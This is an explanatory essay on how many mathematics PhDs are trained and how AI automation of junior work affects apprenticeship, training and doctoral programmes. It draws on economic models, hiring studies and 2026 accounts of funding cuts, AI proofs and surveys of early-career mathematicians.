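Larson and colleagues estimated *R* at 7.8 for engineering in the United States, which means that 12.8% of new PhDs can become professors if the number of posts stays fixed. At that rate, an engineering school with 100 professors who each work for 30 years would train 780 PhDs in that time, or 26 a year. About 3.3 professors would retire each year, so 22 or 23 of the 26 new PhDs would have to find other work. If the school added two posts a year, it could hire 5.3 of the 26, or about one in five. To hire them all, it would have to add nearly 23 posts in the first year alone.

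In mathematics, the ratio of doctorates to academic jobs depends heavily on which jobs are counted. Around 2019, American universities awarded 2.7 mathematics doctorates for each tenure-track hire, but 8.2 for each hire by a research department, a slightly worse ratio than in engineering. Most academic jobs for mathematicians involve a lot of teaching and few or no doctoral students, so an average PhD graduate has a fair chance of becoming a professor but is unlikely to train new PhDs.

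*Discover* counters that many PhDs don't want to be professors. If half of them would rather work in industry, each professor can train two without disappointing anyone, and *R* should be 2. Larson and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how many opt out. Surveys can't easily measure that share, because people who see no prospect of a post may decide they never wanted one. With an *R* of 7.8, though, there would be enough professorships for everyone who wanted one only if about seven in eight PhDs preferred to leave academia.

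People also now leave research sooner. Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh followed authors in astronomy, ecology and robotics for *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018). Half of those who began publishing in the 1960s had stopped after 35 years, but in the 2010s it took five years for half to stop. If the same fraction left every year, those figures would mean annual losses of about 2% and 13%. The share of scientists who never led a paper in their career rose from 25% to 60%.

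Part of the fall is probably due to students and technicians now being named as authors when they once would not have been, since many of them never planned to stay. The three fields also don't include mathematics, where large teams are rare. Even so, the fall is too large to dismiss, and it affects the argument about skill, because someone who leaves after five years has learned a good deal from their supervisors but has had little time to teach anyone else.

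### Whether there can be too many and too few at once

Romer argued that the United States might have too few scientists even while it spent generously on research. Let *N* be the number of scientists, *w* their average wage and *E* total spending on them, so that

*E* = *N* × *w*

If the government increases *E* by 10% and no more people become scientists, wages rise by 10% and the country gets no extra research. More generally, suppose a 1% rise in wages attracts *s*% more scientists. For small changes, the share of the extra spending that pays for more people is then *s*/(1 + *s*), which is zero when *s* is 0 and half when *s* is 1.

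*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* supports the premise with American wage data. It found that government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, because the number of scientists responds so little to spending. Romer therefore wanted some of the money to go toward training more scientists, through a new type of fellowship for graduate students and grants that would reward universities for graduating more science students.

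Romer's conclusion and the charge of overproduction can both be true because they concern different markets. A company that wants more scientists can raise its pay, but the number of posts at a university depends on its budget and student numbers, so extra candidates mostly increase the competition for those posts. In the same year, companies could bid up the wages of mathematicians who can work on their problems while hundreds of others compete for each post in pure mathematics. More doctoral places would help the companies only if the new students learned something the companies wanted and were willing to leave academia.

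A country can also need more PhDs even when PhDs themselves would be better off if there were fewer of them. The figures below are invented and apply to a PhD who doesn't get an academic post.

| | Student | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | −$200,000 in lost earnings | −$150,000 in public money | −$350,000 |
| Later benefit | +$150,000 in higher earnings | +$300,000 | +$450,000 |
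| Balance | −$50,000 | +$150,000 | +$100,000 |

If an extra PhD brings society a net gain of $100,000 but leaves the student $50,000 worse off than taking a job, then both sides of the dispute are right, because society trains too few PhDs and yet the degree is a bad deal for the student. The obvious remedy is to pay students more, since everyone else could give each student $50,000 and still come out ahead. But if everyone else spent $150,000 on the training and got a benefit of only $100,000, adding the student's loss would bring the total loss to $100,000, and the country would be overproducing PhDs by anybody's standard. Nobody has measured this benefit for an extra mathematics PhD. A master's degree might also provide most of it at a much lower cost, which would favour training many students but fewer of them to doctoral level.

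Romer estimated that a science doctorate takes four to eight years, during which the student gives up most of the salary a graduate could earn. Universities, meanwhile, get cheap teaching. In 1990, teaching assistantships were the main source of financial support for about 58% of full-time graduate students in American doctoral mathematics departments. According to the National Academies, when undergraduate numbers rose in the 1970s and 1980s, departments took on more of these assistants and gave them poorer research training. A department therefore has a reason to admit students whether or not they will find research jobs. David's committee warned that teaching demands should not determine how many researchers the country trains.

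Students can't weigh the risk if nobody tells them about it. Romer had an assistant request information from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, including the top ten in mathematics. None sent figures on graduates' earnings, even after a second request, while eight of the top ten business schools did. The National Academies had urged mathematicians to publish completion rates for doctoral programmes every year. A department that published both sets of figures would probably lose some applicants. If it still needed as many people to teach calculus, it would have to raise stipends or hire qualified teachers, and more of the cost of training many people would fall on the institutions that benefit from it.

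## What happens to training when machines take over junior work

Most professionals learn much of their job at work, and employers usually recover the cost from what trainees produce. The economist Gary Becker explained why employers would be reluctant to pay for training otherwise. He distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the employer that provides it.

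Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 teaching a graduate to negotiate contracts, which raises the graduate's output by $40,000 a year. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer nearly all of that $40,000 as extra pay. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the graduate, and either way it doesn't get its $100,000 back. Becker concluded that firms in a competitive labour market would pay for specific training but not for general training.

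The trainee could pay instead, for example by accepting low wages. But many trainees have no savings, and a lender can't repossess what they have learned. Employers do pay for some general training when rivals can't easily find or assess the trained workers. Kessler and Lülfesmann also argue in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) that an employer has more to gain from general training if it can offer specific training too. These exceptions reduce Becker's problem but don't eliminate it.

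### How junior work pays for training

Apprenticeship solves the problem by having trainees do work that covers the cost of their training. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives an example in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. The associate earns much less but learns the trade, and the firm recovers its costs before a rival can hire the associate away.

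Garicano and Rayo (2013) worked out how long such an arrangement would last in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*. In their model, an expert can pass on knowledge at any speed. The novice has no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The expert keeps everything the novice produces during training, so the novice stays only to learn what the expert has not yet taught.

Suppose a fully trained person produces *b* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and training lasts *n* years. After *t* years, a novice who can produce *y*(*t*) a year could leave with skills worth *y*(*t*)/*r*. A novice who stays earns nothing for another *n* − *t* years and then *b* a year for good, which is worth (*b*/*r*)·e^(−*r*(*n* − *t*)). The expert teaches as much as possible without making it worthwhile to leave, so

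*y*(*t*) = *b*·e^(−*r*(*n* − *t*))

Discounted to the start of training, each year's output is worth *b*·e^(−*rn*), and the expert's total gain is

*n*·*b*·e^(−*rn*)

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of work, but the novice has to start at a lower level. The gain is largest when training lasts *n* = 1/*r* years, where *r* is the interest rate, so at a rate of 10% training lasts ten years. The novice begins with enough free instruction to produce *b*/e, or 37% of full output, and earns the rest of the instruction through work.

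All of this delay is wasteful, because the expert could have taught everything on the first day. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) found in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* that apprentices may also work inefficiently hard in exchange for training. A shorter apprenticeship could therefore be better, provided experts still offer one.

### Whether a trainee is still worth hiring

AI can do some of the work that trainees offer in exchange for training. It can also make trained experts more productive, which gives them more to teach. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare these two effects using the expertise leverage ratio, *b*/*a*, where *b* is the output of a fully trained person and *a* is the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), careers are certain to be at least as profitable as before AI.

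This threshold comes from the arithmetic of the 2013 model. A novice who knows less than the machine has nothing to sell, so the expert must train the novice up to *a* for free. If *b*/*a* is above e, the expert would have started the novice at *b*/e anyway, which is higher than *a*, so training still lasts 1/*r* years. If the ratio is below e, the novice starts at *a*, training lasts ln(*b*/*a*)/*r* years, and the expert gains *a*·ln(*b*/*a*)/*r*.

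The table applies these formulas to invented salaries, with an interest rate of 10%.

| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a trained person | $200,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Output of a novice just better than AI | | $60,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| Ratio | | 5 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 10 years | 4.1 years | 10 months |
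| Value of the novice's work to the expert | $736,000 | $1,104,000 | $649,000 | $191,000 |

With a ratio of 5, training is more profitable than before. At 1.5, the expert gains less but would probably still take a novice. At 1.09, nobody would offer a place if recruiting and settling in a novice costs $250,000.

A ratio below e doesn't always make training less profitable. If a trained person produced $500,000 and a novice barely better than AI produced $250,000, the ratio would be only 2, but the novice's work would be worth $1.73 million to the expert. Training is certain to survive when the ratio is above e, but below e the outcome depends on the dollar amounts.

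Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a real profession. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company could compare what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone. That matches the definition in an earlier version of the paper. The result would soon be out of date because both amounts change with each new generation of AI.

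### How growth can slow without any loss of jobs

Training can also get worse while every beginner still has a job, because what beginners learn depends on whom they work for. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices are all alike and have no money. Each works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

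An expert's project requires *N* units of routine work, where a unit is what one novice can do. Machines can do *I* of these units, so the expert hires *N* − *I* novices. This number is greater than one, so there aren't enough novices for every expert. Only the most skilled 1/(*N* − *I*) of experts produce anything, and the next generation learns only from them.

Suppose the share of experts above skill level *q* is proportional to *q*^(−1/θ), where a larger θ means more people with exceptional skill. The lowest skill at which an expert can hire then rises each generation by a factor λ that satisfies λ^(−1/θ) = 1/(*N* − *I*). This gives

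λ = (*N* − *I*)^θ

Output grows by the same factor in the long run.

In one of Ide's illustrations, *N* is 2.7, *I* is 1, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Each working expert then has 1.7 novices, and output grows by 30% per generation. If better machines raise *I* to 1.2, output immediately rises by about 22%, partly because machines do more of the work and partly because the share of experts who can find novices rises from 59% to 67%. But the best experts now train only 1.5 novices each, and growth falls to 22% per generation. By the fourth generation after the change, output is about 5% lower than it would have been without the better machines.

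Novices would pay to keep working with the best experts, but they can pay only by accepting lower wages, and wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore have no reason to consider the full value of the training places they are cutting.

Growth can continue forever only if the supply of ever better ideas or experts is unlimited, which is a strong assumption. If exceptional skill is rarer than the formula allows, long-run growth fades to zero with or without automation. The more general claim that a generation does worse if it learns from weaker people needs less support, and Waldinger's study of mathematics students in Nazi Germany is good evidence for it.

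Automation could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough time. If each expert could run 20% more projects, with 1.5 novices on each project, each would train 1.8 novices and growth would rise. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but concedes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced novices went.

Fewer junior jobs needn't mean fewer experts later, either. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms whose juniors have a fixed chance each year of becoming seniors. In the long run,

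juniors per senior = *d*ₛ / ((1 − *d*ⱼ)·*q*)

where *d*ₛ and *d*ⱼ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and *q* is the share of juniors who qualify as seniors. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and 10% of juniors qualify, a firm needs 1.25 juniors for each senior. If AI helps people learn twice as fast, it needs only 0.625 and still produces enough seniors.

If AI makes workers more productive but doesn't help them learn faster, the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. Before that, firms may stop hiring juniors because their existing seniors can do more of the work. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during this freeze a "lost cohort". The freeze leads to a shortage of seniors, and firms then hire many juniors at once. This cycle resembles the booms and busts in American physics.

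### How sensible choices can run down skill and knowledge

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), people learn from the tasks they do rather than from a particular expert. Workers learn faster in industries that leave more tasks to people. They choose when to become managers, who combine their skill with technology to create and maintain new tasks. Cheaper technology therefore takes away tasks that beginners learn from, but it also helps managers create new ones.

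When people can learn enough at work, the same economy can settle into either of two stable states. In the high-learning state, workers' wages are low, so firms automate little. People get plenty of practice and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next generation to learn from. In the low-learning state, workers' wages are higher, so firms automate more and people learn less. The industry ends up with less managerial skill and fewer new tasks.

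Output and people's lifetime welfare are higher in the high-learning state, even though beginners are paid less there. Firms earn about the same profit in both states, so they have little reason to push the economy towards the better one.

Afrouzi and colleagues show that the same conditions can lead an economy to either a high-learning or a low-learning state, though only one outcome is possible when its capacity for learning is low. Cheaper technology increases learning in the high-learning state but reduces it in the low-learning one. In the extreme case, machines do all the entry-level work and nobody learns anything on the job. A government can't use their result to tell which state its economy is in.

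Knowledge can also decline if people stop sharing what they learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Investors, for example, have to know how bonds work and how soon they will need their money. Studying the problem teaches them about both, and a little of what they learn adds to a stock of general knowledge that everyone can use.

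An AI system that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person gains by following the advice, but the community loses what their study would have added to general knowledge, which nobody paid them for. As general knowledge shrinks, studying also becomes less useful, because people have less to help them interpret what they find. If people readily study less and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everybody still gets good personal advice.

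Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But Stack Overflow could also be less active because programmers no longer post routine questions whose answers added little.

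The prediction of total collapse assumes that machines cannot add to general knowledge without people. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate its own data, some general knowledge survives. The prediction also fits knowledge that needs constant renewal, such as how markets behave, better than it fits mathematics, where old proofs stay correct even if fewer people understand them.

### Where the remedies conflict

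| | Why individuals make choices that harm training | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Novices can't pay in advance or make a binding promise to pay later | Loans, grants, or education that brings beginners above AI's level |
| Ide | Wages can't fall far enough for novices to pay the best experts | Enforceable borrowing against future earnings |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | No single firm or worker can change how fast an industry's workers learn | A tax on profits from automation, with a subsidy at the same rate for creating tasks |
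| Acemoglu and colleagues | People ignore what their own learning is worth to others | Less precise AI advice, and better ways to pool knowledge |

Student loans might preserve training in the first two models, because a novice could use the money to pay an expert. They would do little in the third, where one worker's payment is too small to change what a firm automates and the skills are useful throughout the industry. They also wouldn't help much in the fourth, where people stop learning because AI has made it less worthwhile.

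In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, making AI less precise might protect shared knowledge. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the effect of limiting AI would depend on which abilities were limited. Making AI worse at junior tasks would help trainees, but making it worse at expert tasks would reduce what they could eventually earn. Afrouzi and colleagues oppose a general tax on the technology because it would discourage managers from creating new tasks as well as from automating.

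Economists also disagree about whether the first model contains a market failure. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that nobody outside the expert-novice relationship is harmed in it. But Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group, that if the training ladder disappears, "we have a big societal market failure". Even without harm to outsiders, a training place worth more to the expert and novice than it costs can disappear because the novice can't pay for it. Garicano was also thinking of the wider economy, which would eventually lack people able to supervise its AI.

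Several proposals would share the cost of training. Singapore's SkillsFuture programme already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for longer after they finish, but he preferred that universities teach general principles so that graduates can start above AI's level. That might be the cheapest remedy if universities can do it, but AI's level keeps rising while students study.

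### What has happened to junior hiring

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the largest American payroll company to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the exposed occupations, employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds but held steady or grew among older workers. Friebel and colleagues put the early-career decline at 16%. Garicano (2025) notes in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the task itself rather than helping a person do it.

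Using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. As Garicano (2025) summarizes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, it fell mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors, and they also promoted more of the juniors they already had. Promotions reduce the number of juniors too, but the promoted workers are still progressing through their training. However, promotions can't keep rising for long if firms hire hardly any new juniors.

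Both studies compare groups within the same economy, so a general recession can't easily explain their results. But they don't rule out causes specific to the exposed occupations, such as technology companies hiring unusually many people in 2021 and later cutting back. Garicano told the political writer Yascha Mounk that economists were still debating how much of the decline the pandemic had caused, and that official American statistics showed little sign of job losses even among translators and programmers. A study of Brazil makes the international evidence more mixed.

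Danish data give more reason for caution. Friebel and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) also found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but that firms using AI mostly reorganized tasks among their staff rather than cutting jobs. If AI were the main cause of the decline, these firms should have cut more jobs than they did. AI could still have contributed if firms that didn't use it hired less in anticipation of its effects, or lost business to competitors that did use it.

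By June 2026, Ide could cite five studies that found weaker employment among junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. Only anecdotal reports suggested that these workers had moved to weaker employers, such as mid-sized firms that had previously struggled to attract graduates. Studies of earlier shocks show that a person's first employer can affect their earnings and skills for years, so it would be worth following these graduates. Counting entry-level jobs alone would miss the decline in training that Ide's model predicts.

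### Whether people learn while a machine helps

Experiments often find that AI helps beginners most, which seems to conflict with the decline in junior hiring. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant that suggested answers raised novices' productivity by 34%. Cui and colleagues combined experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the real increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

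A firm may use a technology to help its juniors at first, then to replace them once it no longer needs a person to check the answers. Higher productivity with the technology doesn't show that juniors have learned anything, so researchers have to test them without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half were randomly given an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, so on average they learned less without saving much time. Afrouzi and colleagues see the experiment as direct, though preliminary, evidence that people learn by doing tasks themselves. The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show whether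 the AI group would have caught up after a month with the library.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted access to AI improved school students' immediate work but lowered their exam scores once they no longer had it. Garicano told Epoch AI that the customer support agents, by contrast, seemed to have kept some of what they had learned when the assistant was switched off. They still had to deal with each customer themselves, and the assistant showed them how the best agents responded, whereas a student can copy an answer without following the argument. How people use AI therefore seems to matter as much as whether they use it.

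Working near experienced people still helps junior workers. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) studied a large American company that closed offices and later called its staff back. Ide reports that younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to hire these engineers away, as Becker would have predicted.

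### Students paid by grants

Becker's problem matters less in research, because funding agencies and universities pay to train doctoral students knowing that most will work elsewhere. But a professor with a grant may still have to choose between funding a student and buying more computing, and that choice depends on the same bargain as in a law firm.

Training is most vulnerable in laboratory sciences, where professors rely on students and postdocs for much of their output. If AI could do much of their analysis and programming, a professor whose next grant depended on publications would have good reason to hire fewer of them. The field would lose future researchers, but that loss wouldn't appear in the professor's publication record.

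Mathematicians depend less on their students' labour for papers, so AI gives them less reason to stop taking students. But their departments depend on doctoral students for teaching. If AI tutors and marking systems took over much of the work in introductory courses, universities would have less reason to pay doctoral students, even if advisers wanted as many as before.

Ide's mechanism could affect research even if a country kept the same number of doctoral places. Zhang and colleagues found that in laboratory sciences, the most prestigious departments tend to have the largest groups. If those groups shrank first, more students would train in weaker departments. Students couldn't easily keep their places in the stronger ones by offering to work for less, because universities set minimum stipends. A higher minimum wage makes it harder for novices to accept lower pay in exchange for training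 with an expert, but few people would want to solve the problem by leaving students unpaid.

Because their careers depend on publishing, researchers have more reason to share knowledge than the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But they get much more credit for new results than for failed attempts, explanations or answers to other people's questions. If students in a seminar asked a machine instead of a colleague, the colleague would save time, but the other people there might never hear the answer.

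Garicano and Rayo's ratio is hard to apply to research, because nobody can put a price on most theorems. Both parts of the ratio may also be rising quickly. A student who can do something that AI can't may already be close to a finished researcher, which would push the ratio towards 1 unless AI also makes experienced researchers much more productive. A ratio that low could end training in a law firm, but a funding agency can keep paying for training even when students' work no longer covers the cost, if it values the researchers they will become. The agency would have more control over the result by funding fellowships, which can only support people, than by adding the same money to research grants, which professors could spend on computing.

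## The training of mathematicians in 2025 and 2026

American universities began cutting doctoral programmes in mathematics, mainly to save money, before AI systems could solve famous open problems. During 2026 AI systems also became able to solve the kind of problem that advisers give students, and by the autumn many young mathematicians were reconsidering an academic career. More funding could reverse the cuts, but it wouldn't help advisers decide what to give students to work on.

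### Cuts that began with budgets

In 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Analysts expected its spending on mathematics to fall by over 70%, according to Park. Congress rejected most of the cut, and the budget signed in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

Mathematicians lost funding while Congress was still deciding on the budget. The NSF withdrew more than $14 million in grants it had already promised to mathematics programmes, according to a *Scientific American* analysis cited by Park. The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants, about 7% of that amount. In June 2026, *Science* reported that the NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programmes, and that some fields had lost far more than the 5% Congress allowed. Some programmes didn't learn their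 budgets until five months after Congress had approved the money, when departments had already decided how many students to admit.

Park reports that Harvard, Princeton, MIT and the University of California froze hiring. Even a one-year freeze can remove most of the permanent posts that postdocs would have applied for that year.

George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics for autumn 2026. Mathematics was one of five programmes that the university paused so that it could keep paying its existing students, according to the Chinese news report *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (封面新闻, 2026). The department has since announced fully funded places for autumn 2027, so the gap should last one year. Park also reports that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half and that Chicago announced a 30% reduction, but gives no separate figures for mathematics.

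In a survey by the Association of American Universities, 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 than the year before, 封面新闻 reports. Yale blamed tighter budgets for its limits on graduate enrolment, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment*. The University of Virginia had fewer applicants as well as smaller programmes, according to preliminary figures reported in The Cavalier Daily's *Federal funding uncertainty sparks fewer admissions to University doctoral programs* (2026).

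About 3,000 people must start a doctorate in mathematics or statistics in the United States each year for roughly 2,000 to finish. If mathematics followed the average cut of 15%, there would be about 450 fewer new students. Departments could still fill their tenure-track posts from the surplus of PhDs, but they would have fewer candidates to choose from if the cuts continued for several years.

AI probably had little to do with the cuts for autumn 2026. American departments make most of their doctoral offers by mid-April, and OpenAI's model didn't disprove Erdős's conjecture until May. Park (2026) notes in *The Wandering Must Continue* that West Virginia University voted in September 2023 to end its graduate programmes in mathematics to close a budget deficit. Park worries that administrators will decide that machines have made mathematicians unnecessary, but doesn't name a university that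 cut its programme for that reason.

Dartmouth is a less clear case. In November 2026 the college announced that it would admit no doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28, instead of the usual seven to nine. The department's professors learned of the decision on 6 November, and nobody will read the applications students had already sent. The official reason is a review of the department, but Dartmouth is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending (D'Agostino, 2026, *It Is a Small Math Program*).

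封面新闻 reports that an anonymous Dartmouth mathematics professor gave several other reasons: federal support for theoretical research had fallen, administrators preferred AI and interdisciplinary work, and AI's progress had raised doubts about traditional doctoral training. The professor estimated that each doctorate costs at least $500,000 over five years. Skipping a cohort of eight would save about $4 million, a small part of what Dartmouth needs. The professor was not speaking for the administration, so it is unclear how much AI influenced the decision.

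Policymakers could still use AI to argue for future cuts. A White House report argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

Park reports that four Chinese science agencies issued a joint plan in 2019 to strengthen mathematical research, including pure mathematics. China's national plan for 2021 to 2025 put mathematics first among the basic sciences in which it would build research centres and train elite students. These plans suggest that the American cuts were a national choice, though they don't show how much China spent or how many students it trained. The effects of AI are less confined to one country. In the Netherlands, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) sets out a draft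 national response for mathematicians to discuss in December 2026.

### What AI systems had proved by December 2026

In July, soon after the Erdős disproof, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture concerns when one polynomial transformation can undo another. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems.

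In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down in finite time. The AI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof. By late November, Brune and van Erven could add the case without an outside force, and also the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed.

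On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers written by its models, covering almost every branch of mathematics. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said the papers solved every problem he had been working on (Tsingos, *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*, 2026). Before that release, 25 Fields medallists had published an open letter criticizing AI companies for using unsolved problems to test their models. Nine mathematicians also formed an unpaid group to advise OpenAI and other companies on releasing results responsibly (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

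### Finding problems for students

A student's first research problem should be clearly stated, small enough to finish and open to methods the student can learn quickly. Advisers often find such problems among the open questions in recent papers. The same features make a problem suitable for an AI system, which can try known methods much faster than a student. Experienced mathematicians can respond by spending more time choosing questions or building theories. This is harder for students, who usually learn those skills by working on smaller problems.

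The University of Minnesota Duluth has run a summer research programme for undergraduates since 1977. In 2026, ten students spent nine weeks there, each working on an open problem in or near combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In a typical year, almost every student writes a publishable paper. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026), who helped run the programme, describe what changed that summer.

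A month before the students arrived, the organizers gave ChatGPT 5.4 Pro 20 problems they might have assigned. It solved eight, with little more prompting than "keep trying". Many of the solutions would have made excellent undergraduate papers, or even doctoral-level ones, if a person had found them. The organizers dropped the problems ChatGPT had made substantial progress on and assigned the rest.

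That may not work for much longer. If a model can solve a share *s* of the candidate problems, the number of candidates needed to find ten that it can't solve is about

10/(1 − *s*)

If the model could solve 40% of candidate problems, as it did at Duluth, the organizers would need 17 candidates to find ten it couldn't solve. They would need 50 if it could solve 80%, and 200 if it could solve 95%. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder for students. The problems used at Duluth in 2026 were harder than usual, and slow progress frustrated some students.

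The students still did well, and many solved difficult problems with little or no help from AI. Only a minority seemed to use it often. The organizers had asked them to think about a difficulty for about a day before consulting AI. Some projects left students to find their own questions about a recently defined object. One student found so many results that the organizers had to stop the research to leave time for writing. Students who preferred a definite goal did less well with these projects.

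AI often gave bad advice about what to work on. Some students spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures it had suggested. Others gave up too soon because it had called a problem difficult, while a few succeeded with ideas it had dismissed. A group of geometers argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) that mathematicians should never let a machine decide which questions are important. The Duluth students' experience is a practical reason to follow that advice for now, though later models may have better judgment.

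The evidence from Duluth is encouraging but limited. It consists of mentors' accounts of their own ten students in a selective programme, with no comparison group. Axiom Math helped fund the programme, and Defant began a residency at the company while working on the article. The students also had two directors, four advisers and 20 short-term visitors to talk to, which few doctoral programmes could afford.

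For 2027, Defant and colleagues plan to ask students in advance what kind of problem they would enjoy, offer more open-ended projects and hold a weekly workshop on using AI. They regret discarding the problems that ChatGPT solved, because students could have built on its solutions. Advisers elsewhere often assign problems that they already more or less know how to solve. If a problem is meant to train the student, it may not matter that a machine can solve it too, but the student will find the result harder to publish.

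### A survey of graduate students and postdocs

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three early-career mathematicians at MIT, asked their peers how AI was affecting their plans. Their paper, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), covers 268 replies received between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question about continuing in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months.

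The 70% includes everyone whose estimated chance of staying fell, whether from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%, so it isn't the share who plan to leave. If those respondents had each lowered their estimate by ten percentage points and the others hadn't changed theirs, the share expected to stay would have fallen by only seven points.

The sample was also not random. Brandenberger and colleagues asked people at other universities to forward an online form to their departments, and it also spread through group chats. American universities had about 15,000 doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics and statistics in 2024, so fewer than 2% of them replied. Worried people may have been more likely to take part. If those who had become less likely to stay replied at three times the rate of everyone else, their true share would be about 44%.

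OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result just as Brandenberger and colleagues were preparing to send out the survey, and almost everyone had replied before the release of 722 papers in October, so opinions may have changed a lot since then. Some respondents would have left academia anyway, as many new PhDs do. People who intend to leave also don't always do so, particularly if other jobs turn out to be hard to get. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check".

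Even so, the result is a serious warning, and the written comments help to explain it. Several respondents feared for their jobs. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Others thought hiring committees would expect dozens of papers from each candidate, which would favour people who could afford the best models. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves. Respondents who disagreed about AI in general mostly shared three worries: its effects outside mathematics, the extra work for reviewers and unequal access to computing.

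Some respondents disliked what the work was becoming. One would rather leave than do mathematics with as much AI as possible, even if able to compete for jobs. An anonymous doctoral student made a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student loves spending weeks failing to prove something and slowly seeing why the answer has to be what it is, and has decided to leave academia after the doctorate, a decision that more secure jobs would not change.

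Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, fears that mathematics is about to lose a generation. In a reply to the student, which Proofs and Prompts also published in 2026, he argues that young mathematicians should stay and help shape the profession because nobody is in charge of what it becomes. That is a good reason to stay for people who want to reform mathematics, but a weaker one for those who want to solve hard problems. The second group may include many future members of the frontier community, but the survey didn't measure how promising its respondents were.

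### More hopeful mathematicians in Philadelphia

Many mathematicians were more optimistic at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 people there, from new graduate students to Fields medallists, and many expected AI to help with their own work soon. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, thought that mathematicians would supply the theories and ideas while AI handled technical details. He expected mathematicians to count more of the work as technical detail as AI improved.

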